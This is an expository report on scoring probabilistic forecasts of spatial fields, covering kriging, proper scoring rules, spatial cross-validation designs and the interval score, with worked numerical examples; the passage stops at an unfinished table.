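# Scoring probabilistic forecasts of spatial fields: the interval score, the log predictive score and the variogram score

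## Forecasting a spatial field and scoring the forecast

A spatial field is a quantity that has a value at every point of a region, such as air temperature over a country, ozone over a city or the grade of ore in a body of rock. Instruments measure it at a limited number of places, and statisticians use those readings to predict the values elsewhere. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for the unmeasured values instead of a single best guess. To score the forecast, an analyst calculates a number that compares the distribution with observations left out of the fitting.

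Kriging, the oldest method of this kind, comes from mining and is named after Danie Krige. *From Kriging to Spatial AI* (Fuentes and Patterson, 2026) traces it to his 1951 demonstration that estimates of ore grade improve when they use the association between neighbouring samples. The mathematician Georges Matheron supplied the theory in the 1960s. Machine learning uses nearly the same formulas under the name Gaussian process regression.

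### From readings to a predictive distribution

The theory treats the field as a collection of random variables, one for each location, and one realisation of the collection is one possible surface. *Kriging and Gaussian processes* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the definition that most of the subject relies on, which is that the values of a Gaussian process at any finite set of locations jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution. Two functions then determine the process completely. The mean function gives the mean at each location, and the covariance function sets how strongly the values at two locations vary together.

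A common choice is the exponential covariance $C(h)=\sigma^2 e^{-h/\phi}$, where $h$ is the distance between the two locations, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the field and $\phi$ is a length-scale that controls how fast the covariance decays. This assumes that covariance depends only on distance, which is sometimes unrealistic. Fuentes and Patterson give the example of air pollution under a prevailing wind, where readings may correlate more strongly along the wind than across it.

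Fitting the model means estimating the mean, the covariance parameters and the variance of any measurement noise from the readings. Prediction then consists of conditioning on those readings, which amounts to keeping only the surfaces that agree with them. Let $\mathbf y$ hold noise-free readings at $n$ sites, $\mathbf C$ the covariances among those sites, and $\mathbf c$ the covariances between them and a new location $x_0$. The value at $x_0$ has a normal distribution with mean and variance

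$$m(x_0)=\mu+\mathbf c^\top\mathbf C^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mu\mathbf 1),\qquad s^2(x_0)=C(0)-\mathbf c^\top\mathbf C^{-1}\mathbf c .$$

The mean is the overall level $\mu$ plus an adjustment that depends on how far the readings depart from $\mu$. The variance is the variance of the field minus the part the readings explain. The variance formula does not contain the readings themselves, so for a given covariance the uncertainty depends only on the instruments' locations.

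For several new locations at once, a matrix $\mathbf C_*$ of covariances between sites and new locations replaces the vector $\mathbf c$, and the second formula gives the full forecast covariance matrix, $\mathbf C_{**}-\mathbf C_*^\top\mathbf C^{-1}\mathbf C_*$, where $\mathbf C_{**}$ holds the covariances among the new locations. The off-diagonal entries of the forecast covariance matrix are the covariances between new locations conditional on the readings.

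A small example shows how large those correlations can be. Suppose the field has mean 0, variance 1 and an exponential covariance with a length-scale of 10 km. A single monitor on a straight road reads 1.5, and two villages lie 10 km and 12 km further along. The villages' correlations with the monitor are $e^{-1}=0.37$ and $e^{-1.2}=0.30$, and their correlation with each other is $e^{-0.2}=0.82$. Conditioning on the reading gives predictive means of 0.55 and 0.45 and standard deviations of 0.93 and 0.95. The remaining covariance is $0.82-0.37\times0.30=0.71$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.80. The reading reduces the uncertainty at each village only slightly, and most of the remaining uncertainty is shared. If the forecast is too low at the first village, it will probably be too low at the second.

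A model's *predictive distribution* is the distribution it assigns to unseen values, given the data used to fit it. The formulas above treat the fitted covariance as the true one. A fuller analysis averages the prediction over all the parameter values that are plausible given the data. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, splits the resulting variance into the average variance across those parameter values and the variance of the predicted mean across them. Plugging in a single estimate drops the second part, and Fuentes and Patterson warn that this can understate the uncertainty.

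Many forecasts have no such formula. A weather centre may run its model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions, and a machine-learned model may generate as many maps as the user requests. Each run or map is a draw, a value simulated from the predictive distribution, and the collection of draws represents that distribution.

### Marginal and joint forecasts

The *marginal distribution* at a location is the predictive distribution for that location alone. It is enough to forecast whether frost will reach one orchard. The *joint distribution* covers all the held-out locations together, including the dependence between them. Questions about the total rainfall over a river basin, or about whether two monitors will exceed a legal limit on the same day, depend on the joint distribution, which the marginals do not determine.

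Some methods produce only the marginal distribution at each site. *Deep classifier kriging for probabilistic spatial prediction of air quality index* (2025) compares its method with one that draws independently from a separate normal distribution at each site, and another that draws from a joint Gaussian process across all sites. Maps from the site-by-site method can have the right average and spread everywhere and still look like static, because neighbouring values are drawn independently. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) states that when locations depend on one another, the best attainable scores at single locations do not guarantee the best score for averages over an area.

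A forecast can score well at individual locations and poorly on the relationships between them. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a generative model to forecast weekly sea level 2 to 12 weeks ahead at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida. They drew 500 simulated outcomes for each of 184 starting dates and compared them with random draws from the historical record for the same week of the year. The model did better than the historical draws at every station and lead time on the continuous ranked probability score, which is computed one location at a time. It did worse at every lead time on the variogram score, which uses differences between pairs of stations. The shortfall was largest for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, the pair with the highest observed correlation (0.98).

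Howard and Barnes also shuffled the model's draws separately at each station, which destroys the correlation between stations but leaves every marginal distribution unchanged. The variogram score got worse, so the model had captured some real dependence, though too little or of the wrong kind. Errors in the spread at single stations also affect the variogram score and may explain part of the shortfall.

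### Calibration and sharpness

*Calibration* is the statistical agreement between forecast probabilities and observed outcomes. For example, about 90% of the intervals that a forecaster labels 90% should contain the outcome. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. It depends only on the forecast, so a forecaster can measure it before observing the outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

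Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough. Each day the simulation draws a number $\mu_t$ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu_t$ and issues that second distribution. A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Both pass the usual calibration check, which finds the percentile of each outcome within its predictive distribution and tests whether the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. But the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.3 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's are 4.7.

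Another example in the same study, which Gneiting and colleagues take from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, involves a forecaster who assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third gives a variance of 1.69 when the correct value is 1. Every forecast is wrong, yet over 10,000 days the percentiles were almost perfectly uniform. Later work has therefore called for a stricter definition of calibration. In *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) cite the objection that the 2007 principle is too vague on this point and holds only if calibration is defined more precisely.

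### Scoring rules and propriety

A *scoring rule* is a function $S(F,y)$ that assigns a number to a forecast $F$ and an outcome $y$, and so measures calibration and sharpness on one scale. In this report, lower scores are better. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), treats scores as rewards, so its formulas need a sign change to match. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most recent work treats lower scores as better.

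If outcomes follow a distribution $G$ and the forecaster issues $F$, the expected score is

$$S(F,G)=\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\,[S(F,Y)] .$$

The rule is *proper* if $S(G,G)\le S(F,G)$ for every $F$ and $G$ under consideration, so that no forecast can have a lower expected score than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if the true distribution is also the only forecast that reaches the minimum. A forecaster who believes in $G$ can then minimize their expected score only by issuing $G$. The search for such a rule goes back to 1950, when Glenn Brier wanted a way to score weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not manipulate. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956.

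Propriety guarantees only that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. On any one day, a bad forecast can still score better by luck. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders even with unlimited data, and in practice every forecast is imperfect.

Squared error, $(y-\mu_F)^2$ with $\mu_F$ the forecast mean, is the simplest example of a rule that is *proper but not strictly proper*. Writing $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G^2$ for the true mean and variance, its expected value is

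$$\sigma_G^2+(\mu_G-\mu_F)^2 .$$

Squared error is lowest when the forecast has the right mean, and it does not depend on the forecast variance. A forecast that is far too confident or far too vague therefore scores as well as the true distribution if its mean is right. Such rules are sometimes informally called "semi-proper", but the label does not specify which features of the forecast the score leaves undetermined. Squared error leaves everything except the mean undetermined. The interval score depends only on the two endpoints of a prediction interval, and the variogram score does not change if the same constant is added to the forecast at every location. The log predictive score, by contrast, is strictly proper. R-universe's *Prediction scores*, a software guide, notes that a rule that gives every forecast the same score is technically proper but useless.

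Analysts keep using scoring rules that are not strictly proper, and Pic and colleagues give a good reason. A better expected squared error means that the forecast mean has improved, whereas a better value of a strictly proper score, such as the continuous ranked probability score, means that the distribution as a whole is closer to the truth, and analysts need further checks to find out where.

### What goes wrong with an improper rule

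Since squared error takes no account of the forecast variance, an obvious repair is to add the variance as a charge for vagueness:

$$(y-\mu_F)^2+\sigma_F^2 .$$

Summed over the observations, this score is the predictive model choice criterion, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to papers by Laud and Ibrahim in 1995 and by Gelfand and Ghosh in 1998. Its expected value for one observation is $\sigma_G^2+(\mu_G-\mu_F)^2+\sigma_F^2$. The forecaster cannot change the first term, but can remove the second by getting the mean right and the third by reporting a variance of zero. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the mean is right, a forecaster who reports the true standard deviation expects a score of 2. Reporting half the true standard deviation lowers the expected score to 1.25, and reporting zero lowers it to 1, the minimum. Among models with equally good means, the criterion therefore favors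 the one with the smallest variance, even if that model is overconfident.

The formula looks respectable because it resembles the textbook sum of squared bias and variance. Lindgren explains that this reading would be correct only if the forecast were itself the true distribution, which is the very thing in question. A proper rule built from the same two ingredients exists, the Dawid–Sebastiani score

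$$\frac{(y-\mu_F)^2}{\sigma_F^2}+\log\sigma_F^2 ,$$

whose expected value is lowest when both the mean and the variance are right.

An analyst can also use the improper version by accident. Averaging the squared distances from the forecast draws to the observation again gives the squared error of the mean plus the forecast variance, which Gneiting and Raftery list among the improper rules. Averaging the draws first, then squaring the distance from that average to the observation, avoids the problem.

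Gneiting and Raftery's study of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest shows how much damage an improper scoring rule can do. The 48-hour forecasts came from five runs of a weather model, covered the first half of 2000, and were checked against 16,015 observations. The runs agreed too closely, with a typical spread of 2.13 millibars against a typical error of 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery centred a normal distribution on the average of the five runs, set its standard deviation to $r$ times their spread, and found which $r$ scored best under each rule.

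Under four proper rules, the best-scoring values were between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecast, as the data required. Under two intuitive but improper rules, they were 0.05 and 0.02. One of these rules was the predictive density at the observed value, which would have been proper if its logarithm had been taken. The other was the forecast probability of landing within one millibar of the observation. An analyst who relied on either would have concluded that the forecasts had almost no uncertainty, although the model's typical error exceeded 3 millibars.

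### The two-location example

A small example with a known true distribution shows what affects each score. The values at two locations, much like the two villages on the road, follow a bivariate normal distribution with means 0, standard deviations 1 and correlation 0.8. Five forecasters each issue a bivariate normal distribution for the pair. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others and give the spread that each forecast implies for the average of the two values and for their difference.

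| Forecast | Both means | Both standard deviations | Correlation | Standard deviation of the average | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| wide | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| shifted | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Applying Howard and Barnes's shuffling to the correct forecast would produce the "independent" forecast. The independent forecast has exactly the right marginal distribution at both locations, so it passes any check that looks at one location at a time. But it understates the uncertainty in the average of the two values and greatly overstates the uncertainty in their difference. It also puts the chance that both values exceed 1 at 2.5%, when the true figure is about 9.8%.

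The "narrow", "wide" and "shifted" forecasts have the right correlation but the wrong marginals. At each location, the narrow forecast's 90% interval contains the truth only 59% of the time, a more severe version of the pressure ensemble's fault. The wide forecast's interval is four times as broad and contains the truth 99.9% of the time. The shifted forecast is as sharp as the correct one but one standard deviation too high, so its interval contains the truth 74% of the time. It still gives exactly the right distribution for the difference between the two locations, because the shift cancels.

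Real forecasts combine these faults, and nobody knows the true distribution of real data. The analyst has one observation at each held-out location and has to estimate the expected score by averaging. Here we know the true distribution, so we can calculate the expected score of each of the five forecasts exactly.

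## Choosing the held-out locations and the distribution to score

With real data, the truth is not known as it was in the two-location example, so the analyst has to score the model against observations it has not used. A model tends to score too well on the data it was fitted to. Lindgren fitted a regression to 20 simulated points and compared its Dawid–Sebastiani score with that of the model that had generated the data. On those 20 points the fitted model scored 0.94 and the true model 1.00, so the fitted model looked better. On 2,000 new points the fitted model scored 1.51 and the true model 1.08. The new points also covered a wider range than the original 20, so part of the gap comes from extrapolation. Extrapolation also matters with spatial data, because a held-out location can be next to an instrument or far from all of them.

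### Random locations, blocks and future times

The simplest design holds out a random subset of the locations. In cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into parts, called folds, and predicts each fold from the rest. Leave-one-out cross-validation has a single observation in each fold.

When held-out locations are chosen at random, most have close neighbours in the fitting data, so the score measures interpolation. On the road with a single monitor from the previous section, the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.43 at 1 km from the monitor, 0.93 at 10 km, and practically 1 at 30 km, as if there were no monitor. A good average score at locations 1 km from a monitor is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a forecast 30 km away.

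Block designs hold out every location in a region, so the model must fill a large gap or extrapolate. Some also discard a buffer of observations around the block, so that no fitting data lie just across the boundary. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (Mahoney, Johnson and Silge, 2023) reports simulations in which spatial designs generally estimated a model's error better than random folds did, especially designs that combined blocks with buffers.

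The choice of held-out locations can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) gives examples from ecology. For a global map of nematode abundance, the share of variance explained was 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation. For forest biomass in central Africa, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the cross-validation design.

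Neither random nor blocked cross-validation always estimates the map's error correctly. In 2021 Wadoux and colleagues argued that analysts should avoid spatial cross-validation because it makes the model extrapolate in ways that the finished map may not require. Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended their simulation, which predicts forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin. They ran it 100 times for each of four layouts of the training points and compared the estimated error with the true error over the whole map. Random folds gave a fair estimate when the training points lay at random across the area, but underestimated the error when the points were clustered. Spatial blocks overestimated the error when the points lay at random or nearly so.

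Their remedy is to make predicting the held-out points as hard as predicting the map. The analyst measures the distance from each place on the map to its nearest training point, then chooses folds so that the distances from held-out points to the remaining data have a similar distribution. This worked well in every layout except the one in which the training points all lay outside the area to be mapped, where every form of cross-validation was too optimistic. These experiments measured the error of point predictions, but the argument also applies to probabilistic scores because distance from the data affects the width of the predictive distribution.

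A random sample of locations from the whole area would avoid the problem. Mao, Martin and Reich (2020), in *Valid model-free spatial prediction*, prove that if locations are independent random draws from one distribution, the pairs of location and value are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. A held-out location is then typical of a new location from the same sampling scheme. Agencies seldom choose monitoring sites at random, because they put instruments in cities, along roads or where access is easy.

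When the forecast concerns the future, the locations can stay the same and the analyst holds out later times. Howard and Barnes's sea-level forecasts at fixed tide gauges are an example. Liu and Rue (2022), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, point out that leaving out one moment in a time series while keeping the moments before and after it tests only how well a model fills in a missing value. To test forecasting, the analyst fits the model up to time $T$, scores the prediction for time $T+k$, and then moves $T$ forward. Good scores show that the model can predict later times at the existing gauges, but give no evidence about places without a gauge.

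### How the design can change the winner

Liu and Rue's leave-group-out cross-validation scores one observation at a time but removes a group of related observations along with it. If the analyst has no specific prediction task, the software builds the group from the observations most correlated with the target under the model. The number of correlation levels removed controls how hard the test is.

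Adin, Krainski and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic cross-validation in structured models*, show how the choice of held-out points can reverse a ranking. They simulated 2,000 successive temperatures that depended on solar radiation, then compared two models. One was a linear regression on a distorted radiation reading. The other was an autoregressive model that ignored radiation and predicted each temperature from its neighbours in time. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, the autoregressive model had the better log score, 0.349 against 0.376 (lower is better). When they held out five consecutive values to predict the middle one, its score rose to 0.824, while the regression's rose only to 0.383. Adin and colleagues then made 500 forecasts of the next 100 values, and the regression was again more accurate, with a typical error of 0.33 against 0.80.

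Spatial blocks can have the same effect. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) compares three spatial regression models of a response rate. The model with the best Akaike information criterion, which balances fit to the data against the number of parameters, had the largest error of the three when whole regions were missing from the fitting data. Another model had a slightly smaller error than the others under random folds, but under blocks it differed from a simpler model by only 0.04 percentage points, while the error varied between 4.2 and 5.7 points from fold to fold. Switching from random folds to blocks raised the spatial models' error by about one percentage point but barely changed that of ordinary regression, which doesn't use data from neighbouring areas.

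Holding out spatial blocks does not always change the ranking of the models. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), a study of fine-particle air pollution, spatial blocks raised every model's error but left the ranking unchanged. An analyst cannot tell in advance whether the ranking will change, so it is worth running both designs whenever the map will cover both well-sampled areas and gaps.

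### Scoring the observation, with its noise

A held-out reading is the value of the field plus measurement error, so its predictive distribution differs from the field's at that location. If the field has predictive variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, the reading has variance $s^2+\tau^2$. R-universe gives the version for uncertain parameters, which replaces $\tau^2$ with its average over the plausible values. It is easy to score a reading against the field's distribution by accident. For instance, Lindgren's example function in R returns the interval for the mean unless the user asks for the observation.

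A simulation by Rambelli and Sigrist (2025), in *An accuracy-runtime trade-off comparison of scalable Gaussian process approximations for spatial data*, supplies realistic numbers. The field has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.5, and the best methods predict the field with a typical error of about 0.19. Suppose that 0.19 is also the standard deviation of the forecast for the field. Then the 90% intervals are

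$$\text{field: } \pm1.645\times0.19=\pm0.31,\qquad \text{reading: } \pm1.645\times\sqrt{0.19^2+0.5}=\pm1.20 .$$

The interval for the field would contain only about 33% of the readings. The forecast of the field is correct, but an analyst who left out the noise in the readings would conclude that it was badly overconfident.

The mistake also distorts comparisons between models. If the analyst scores field distributions against noisy readings, the best-scoring model is one that reports a standard deviation of 0.73 for the field, nearly four times the correct value. This happens even when the analyst cares about the field itself, as someone estimating people's exposure to pollution may. The readings are the only available check, so the analyst has to forecast readings. Rambelli and Sigrist could score the field directly in their simulations because they had generated it. For real data they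 added the estimated noise variance.

In a joint forecast for several locations, independent noise adds $\tau^2$ to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix and leaves the other entries unchanged, which weakens the correlation between readings. The two villages on the road had a forecast correlation of 0.80. If new instruments there had noise of variance 0.5, and the original monitor remained exact, the correlation between their readings would be 0.51. An analyst who omits the noise therefore gets both the correlations and the interval widths wrong.

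### One location at a time or all together

For a Gaussian process, leave-one-out scoring is cheap. Let $\mathbf Q$ be the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the readings, noise included, with entries $q_{ij}$. Mao and colleagues give the prediction of reading $y_i$ from all the others, for a field with mean zero:

$$\hat y_i=-\frac{1}{q_{ii}}\sum_{j\neq i}q_{ij}\,y_j,\qquad \hat v_i=\frac{1}{q_{ii}} .$$

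One matrix inversion gives a predictive mean and variance for every location. The formula treats the covariance parameters as known, so if the analyst estimated them from all the readings, each held-out value has slightly influenced its own forecast.

Each leave-one-out forecast is a distribution for a single location. Its score tests how well the model uses neighbouring readings. In the two-location example, the correct forecast has a standard deviation of 1 at each location when both values are missing, and 0.6 once the other value is known. But leave-one-out does not test the forecast correlation between two locations that are both missing. If an analyst set every off-diagonal entry of a kriging model's forecast covariance matrix to zero, every leave-one-out score would stay the same.

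The sum of the leave-one-out log scores is not the log score of the joint distribution. The joint density of two values is the density of one times the density of the other given the first. The leave-one-out sum uses the density of each value given the other, so each value is both predicted and used to predict the other. Leave-group-out has the same limit because it removes a group but scores only one member.

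To test dependence between locations, the analyst must hold out several locations together and obtain their joint predictive distribution, either as a covariance matrix or as draws of whole maps. The held-out set may be a block or a random subset, as long as the model predicts all of it from the same remaining data. The interval score needs only the marginal distributions, while the variogram score needs the joint distribution. The log predictive score can use either, but only the joint version tests dependence.

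### The same test for every model

A comparison is fair only if every model predicts the same held-out observations from the same remaining ones. Automatic grouping can violate this without the analyst noticing, because each model would build groups from its own correlations, so the models could be tested on different splits of the data. Adin and colleagues avoided this by using the autoregressive model's groups for both models. Scores for different models at the same observation tend to rise and fall together, which is why R-universe recommends analysing their differences.

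If one method fails to produce predictions at some locations, dropping those locations for that method alone gives it an easier test than the others. Covariates are also part of the conditioning data. The regression that won Adin and colleagues' forecasting test used the radiation readings at the future times. That result is relevant to someone who will have those readings, but someone who must also forecast the radiation should expect larger errors.

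The test set must also not be used to choose or tune the model. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend cross-validation for those steps and a separate test set, split off by the same logic, for the final evaluation. They accept that analysts with small data sets may have to use cross-validation for both.

### A worked design: comparing Gaussian process approximations

Exact Gaussian process calculations become too slow with many observations, because their running time grows with the cube of the number of observations. Rambelli and Sigrist compared eight faster approximations, most of them at up to five levels of computational effort. For the simulated data, they scattered 10,000 training locations over a unit square with one quarter removed. They tested interpolation at another 10,000 locations in the same three quarters and extrapolation at 10,000 locations in the empty quarter. They also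 used two real data sets, one of 25,357 house sales in Lucas County, Ohio, and one of 279,180 measurements of canopy height in a Swiss forest. In each, they used 70% of the observations for fitting and divided the rest equally between interpolation and extrapolation tests.

The table gives some of their average log scores. The scores can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. Vecchia approximations condition each value on a few near neighbours. Tapering sets the covariance to zero beyond a chosen distance. The SPDE method represents the field on a triangular mesh, and FITC relates values at different locations only through a limited number of reference points.

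| Data | Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated field | Vecchia, 80 neighbours | −0.271 | 1.27 |
| Simulated field | Tapering, longest distance | 0.298 | 1.37 |
| House prices, with covariates | Vecchia, 80 neighbours | 0.078 | 0.756 |
| House prices, with covariates | SPDE, coarsest mesh | 0.276 | 0.561 |
| House prices, with covariates | SPDE, finest mesh | 0.080 | 0.740 |
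| Canopy height | Vecchia, 80 neighbours | −1.62 | −0.232 |
| Canopy height | FITC, 400 points | −0.46 | 0.139 |
| Canopy height | FITC, 2,200 points | −0.665 | 1.52 |

In the simulation, the methods' scores differ little under extrapolation. The correlation in the field falls to about 0.05 at a distance of 0.2, and the empty quarter is 0.5 wide, so the training data carry almost no information about most of it. A forecast made without the data, using the field's marginal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, has an expected score of 1.42, while the best methods score 1.27.

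For the house prices, the coarsest SPDE mesh has the best extrapolation score of any method and setting, but it is among the weaker choices for interpolation. Refining the mesh improves interpolation and worsens extrapolation. FITC behaves similarly on canopy height, where adding reference points lowers one score and sharply raises the other. An analyst with only random held-out locations would choose the finer setting in both cases, but that setting is the worse choice for predicting across a large gap.

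The canopy data also show why a probabilistic score is worth computing. In extrapolation, tapering at its longest distance and Vecchia have almost the same typical error, 0.193 and 0.192, but their log scores are −0.004 and −0.232. Their means are about equally accurate, so the difference in log score comes from their predictive spreads.

Vecchia approximations gave the best accuracy for the computing time in almost every experiment. The exception was a set of satellite temperatures recorded in 2023, with a single test set of 200,000 observations, where a method that combines reference points with tapering scored better than Vecchia (1.77 against 1.87) but took far longer. Rambelli and Sigrist think this is probably because the test set contains many extrapolation areas. The average score over a test set that includes both interpolation and extrapolation therefore depends on the proportion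 of each.

Rambelli and Sigrist score each location separately, so their log scores do not measure the forecast dependence between test locations. They repeat the simulations 50 times, which gives standard errors of about 0.005 for Vecchia's interpolation score and 0.02 for its extrapolation score, but they split each real data set only once. The difference between the two best extrapolation scores for house prices without covariates, 0.916 and 0.919, is therefore too small to rank the methods.

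## Computing and reading the interval score

A central 95% prediction interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the predictive distribution to the 97.5% quantile, so the forecast leaves a probability of 2.5% on each side. In general, a central interval at level $1-\alpha$ runs from the $\alpha/2$ quantile $l$ to the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile $u$. If the observation is $y$, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\},$$

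where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In words, the score is the width of the interval plus, if the observation falls outside, $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which it misses. The multiplier is 40 for a 95% interval, 20 for 90% and 4 for 50%.

For a kriging forecast, the endpoints of the 95% interval are the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, with the noise variance included if the held-out values are noisy readings. At the nearer of the two villages on the road, the forecast had mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.93, so the interval runs from −1.27 to 2.37. If an exact instrument there reads 1.0, or any other value inside the interval, the score is the interval's width, 3.64. A reading of 2.47 is 0.10 above the upper endpoint, so the score rises to $3.64+40\times0.10=7.64$. The analyst repeats this at every held-out location and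 averages the scores.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the score to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and many writers call it the Winkler score. In the title of Dunsmore's paper, "calibration" means working back from a measured response to the quantity that produced it, not the reliability of forecast probabilities. Williford, Carter and Field (1979) also call this problem inverse linear regression in *A further look at the Bayesian approach to calibration*. Winkler treated the two endpoints as an underestimate and an overestimate of an unknown quantity, and asked which interval has the lowest expected loss.

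Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, interpret $\alpha$ as setting the trade-off between interval width and miss distance. The two have the same units, so it makes sense to add them once someone has decided how much extra width is worth one unit of miss distance. A person who would accept 40 extra units of width to avoid missing by one unit should report a 95% interval.

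### Why the true quantiles give the lowest expected score

The interval score is a sum of two quantile scores. If a forecaster states $q$ as the quantile at level $\tau$, the quantile score is

$$Q_\tau(q,y)=(\mathbf 1\{y\le q\}-\tau)(q-y).$$

At $\tau=0.975$, each unit of distance costs 0.975 if the observation lies above $q$ and only 0.025 if it lies below. Applying this score to both endpoints gives

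$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y)=\frac{2}{\alpha}\Big[Q_{\alpha/2}(l,y)+Q_{1-\alpha/2}(u,y)\Big].$$

To check this, suppose first that $y$ lies inside the interval. The two quantile scores are $\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)$ and $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-y)$, which add up to $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)$. Multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the width $u-l$. If $y$ lies above $u$, the scores are $\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)$ and $(1-\frac{\alpha}{2})(y-u)$, which add up to $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)+(y-u)$. Multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the width plus the penalty $\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)$.

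Now suppose the outcome follows a distribution with cumulative distribution function $G$, and the forecaster considers raising the upper endpoint by a small amount $\delta$. The width grows by $\delta$ whatever happens. The penalty shrinks by $2\delta/\alpha$, but only if the outcome lies above $u$, which has probability $1-G(u)$. The expected score therefore changes by

$$\delta\Big[1-\frac{2}{\alpha}\big(1-G(u)\big)\Big].$$

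This is negative as long as the true probability above $u$ exceeds $\alpha/2$, so raising the endpoint lowers the expected score until exactly $\alpha/2$ remains above it. Beyond that point, the extra width adds more to the expected score than the smaller penalty removes. The same argument applies to the lower endpoint, so the expected score is lowest at the true $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles. This explains why the meteorologists Hamill and Wilks, who used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995, remarked that they could see no obvious way to game it.

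Gneiting and Raftery's proof also covers scores that first apply any nondecreasing function to the endpoints and the observation. An analyst can therefore score the logarithm of ozone concentration without losing propriety. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts by language models, takes logarithms because otherwise the questions with the largest numbers would dominate the average. But the analyst has to choose the scale before comparing models, since their ranking can depend on it.

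Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, showed that the untransformed version is the only score in this class, apart from rescaling, that treats misses above and below alike and does not change when the same constant is added to the interval and the observation. It also scales with the data, so converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every score by 1.8.

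### The two-location example at 95%

For each forecast in the two-location example, the table gives the forecast's 95% interval at either location and its expected interval score, split into width and penalty.

| Forecast | 95% interval | True coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 |
| independent | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 |
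| narrow | −0.98 to 0.98 | 67% | 1.96 | 6.92 | 8.88 |
| wide | −3.92 to 3.92 | 99.99% | 7.84 | 0.00 | 7.84 |
| shifted | −0.96 to 2.96 | 83% | 3.92 | 3.61 | 7.53 |

Even the correct forecast has an expected penalty, because 5% of outcomes fall outside its interval. The narrow forecast's interval is 1.96 shorter than the correct one, but its expected penalty is about 6.2 higher. The wide forecast almost never misses, so its score is almost entirely width. The shifted forecast has the right width, and nearly all of its penalty comes from outcomes below the lower endpoint. Summing the penalties separately for misses below and above the interval can therefore reveal a bias that the total alone would not.

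The correct forecast and the independent forecast tie exactly because their marginal distributions are the same, and no number of held-out locations would separate them. Forecasts with different marginals also tie if their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles agree. For example, a uniform distribution from −2.06 to 2.06 has almost the same 95% interval as the standard normal, so it too scores 4.68, even though it gives zero probability to values that occur about 4% of the time. A good interval score is therefore evidence about only two quantiles at each location.

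The interval score depends on the forecast only through the interval's two endpoints, so analysts can also score methods that produce intervals without a density. Conformal prediction, for example, builds an interval from the ranks of past prediction errors. Mao and colleagues adapted it to spatial data.

### Coverage and average width can mislead

Many studies report coverage, the share of observations inside the intervals, alongside the average width. Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, since an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the outcome. The usual remedy is to choose the narrowest intervals among those with the right coverage, but a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows how this can go wrong.

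They simulated a process whose variance changes over time,

$$X_{t+1}=\tfrac12X_t+\tfrac12X_t\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

with independent standard normal $\varepsilon_t$. Given $X_t$, the next value is normal with mean $\frac12X_t$ and standard deviation $|1+\frac12X_t|$. It is nearly certain when $X_t$ is close to −2 and very uncertain when $X_t$ is large. They issued 100,000 one-step forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval:

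| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average score, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
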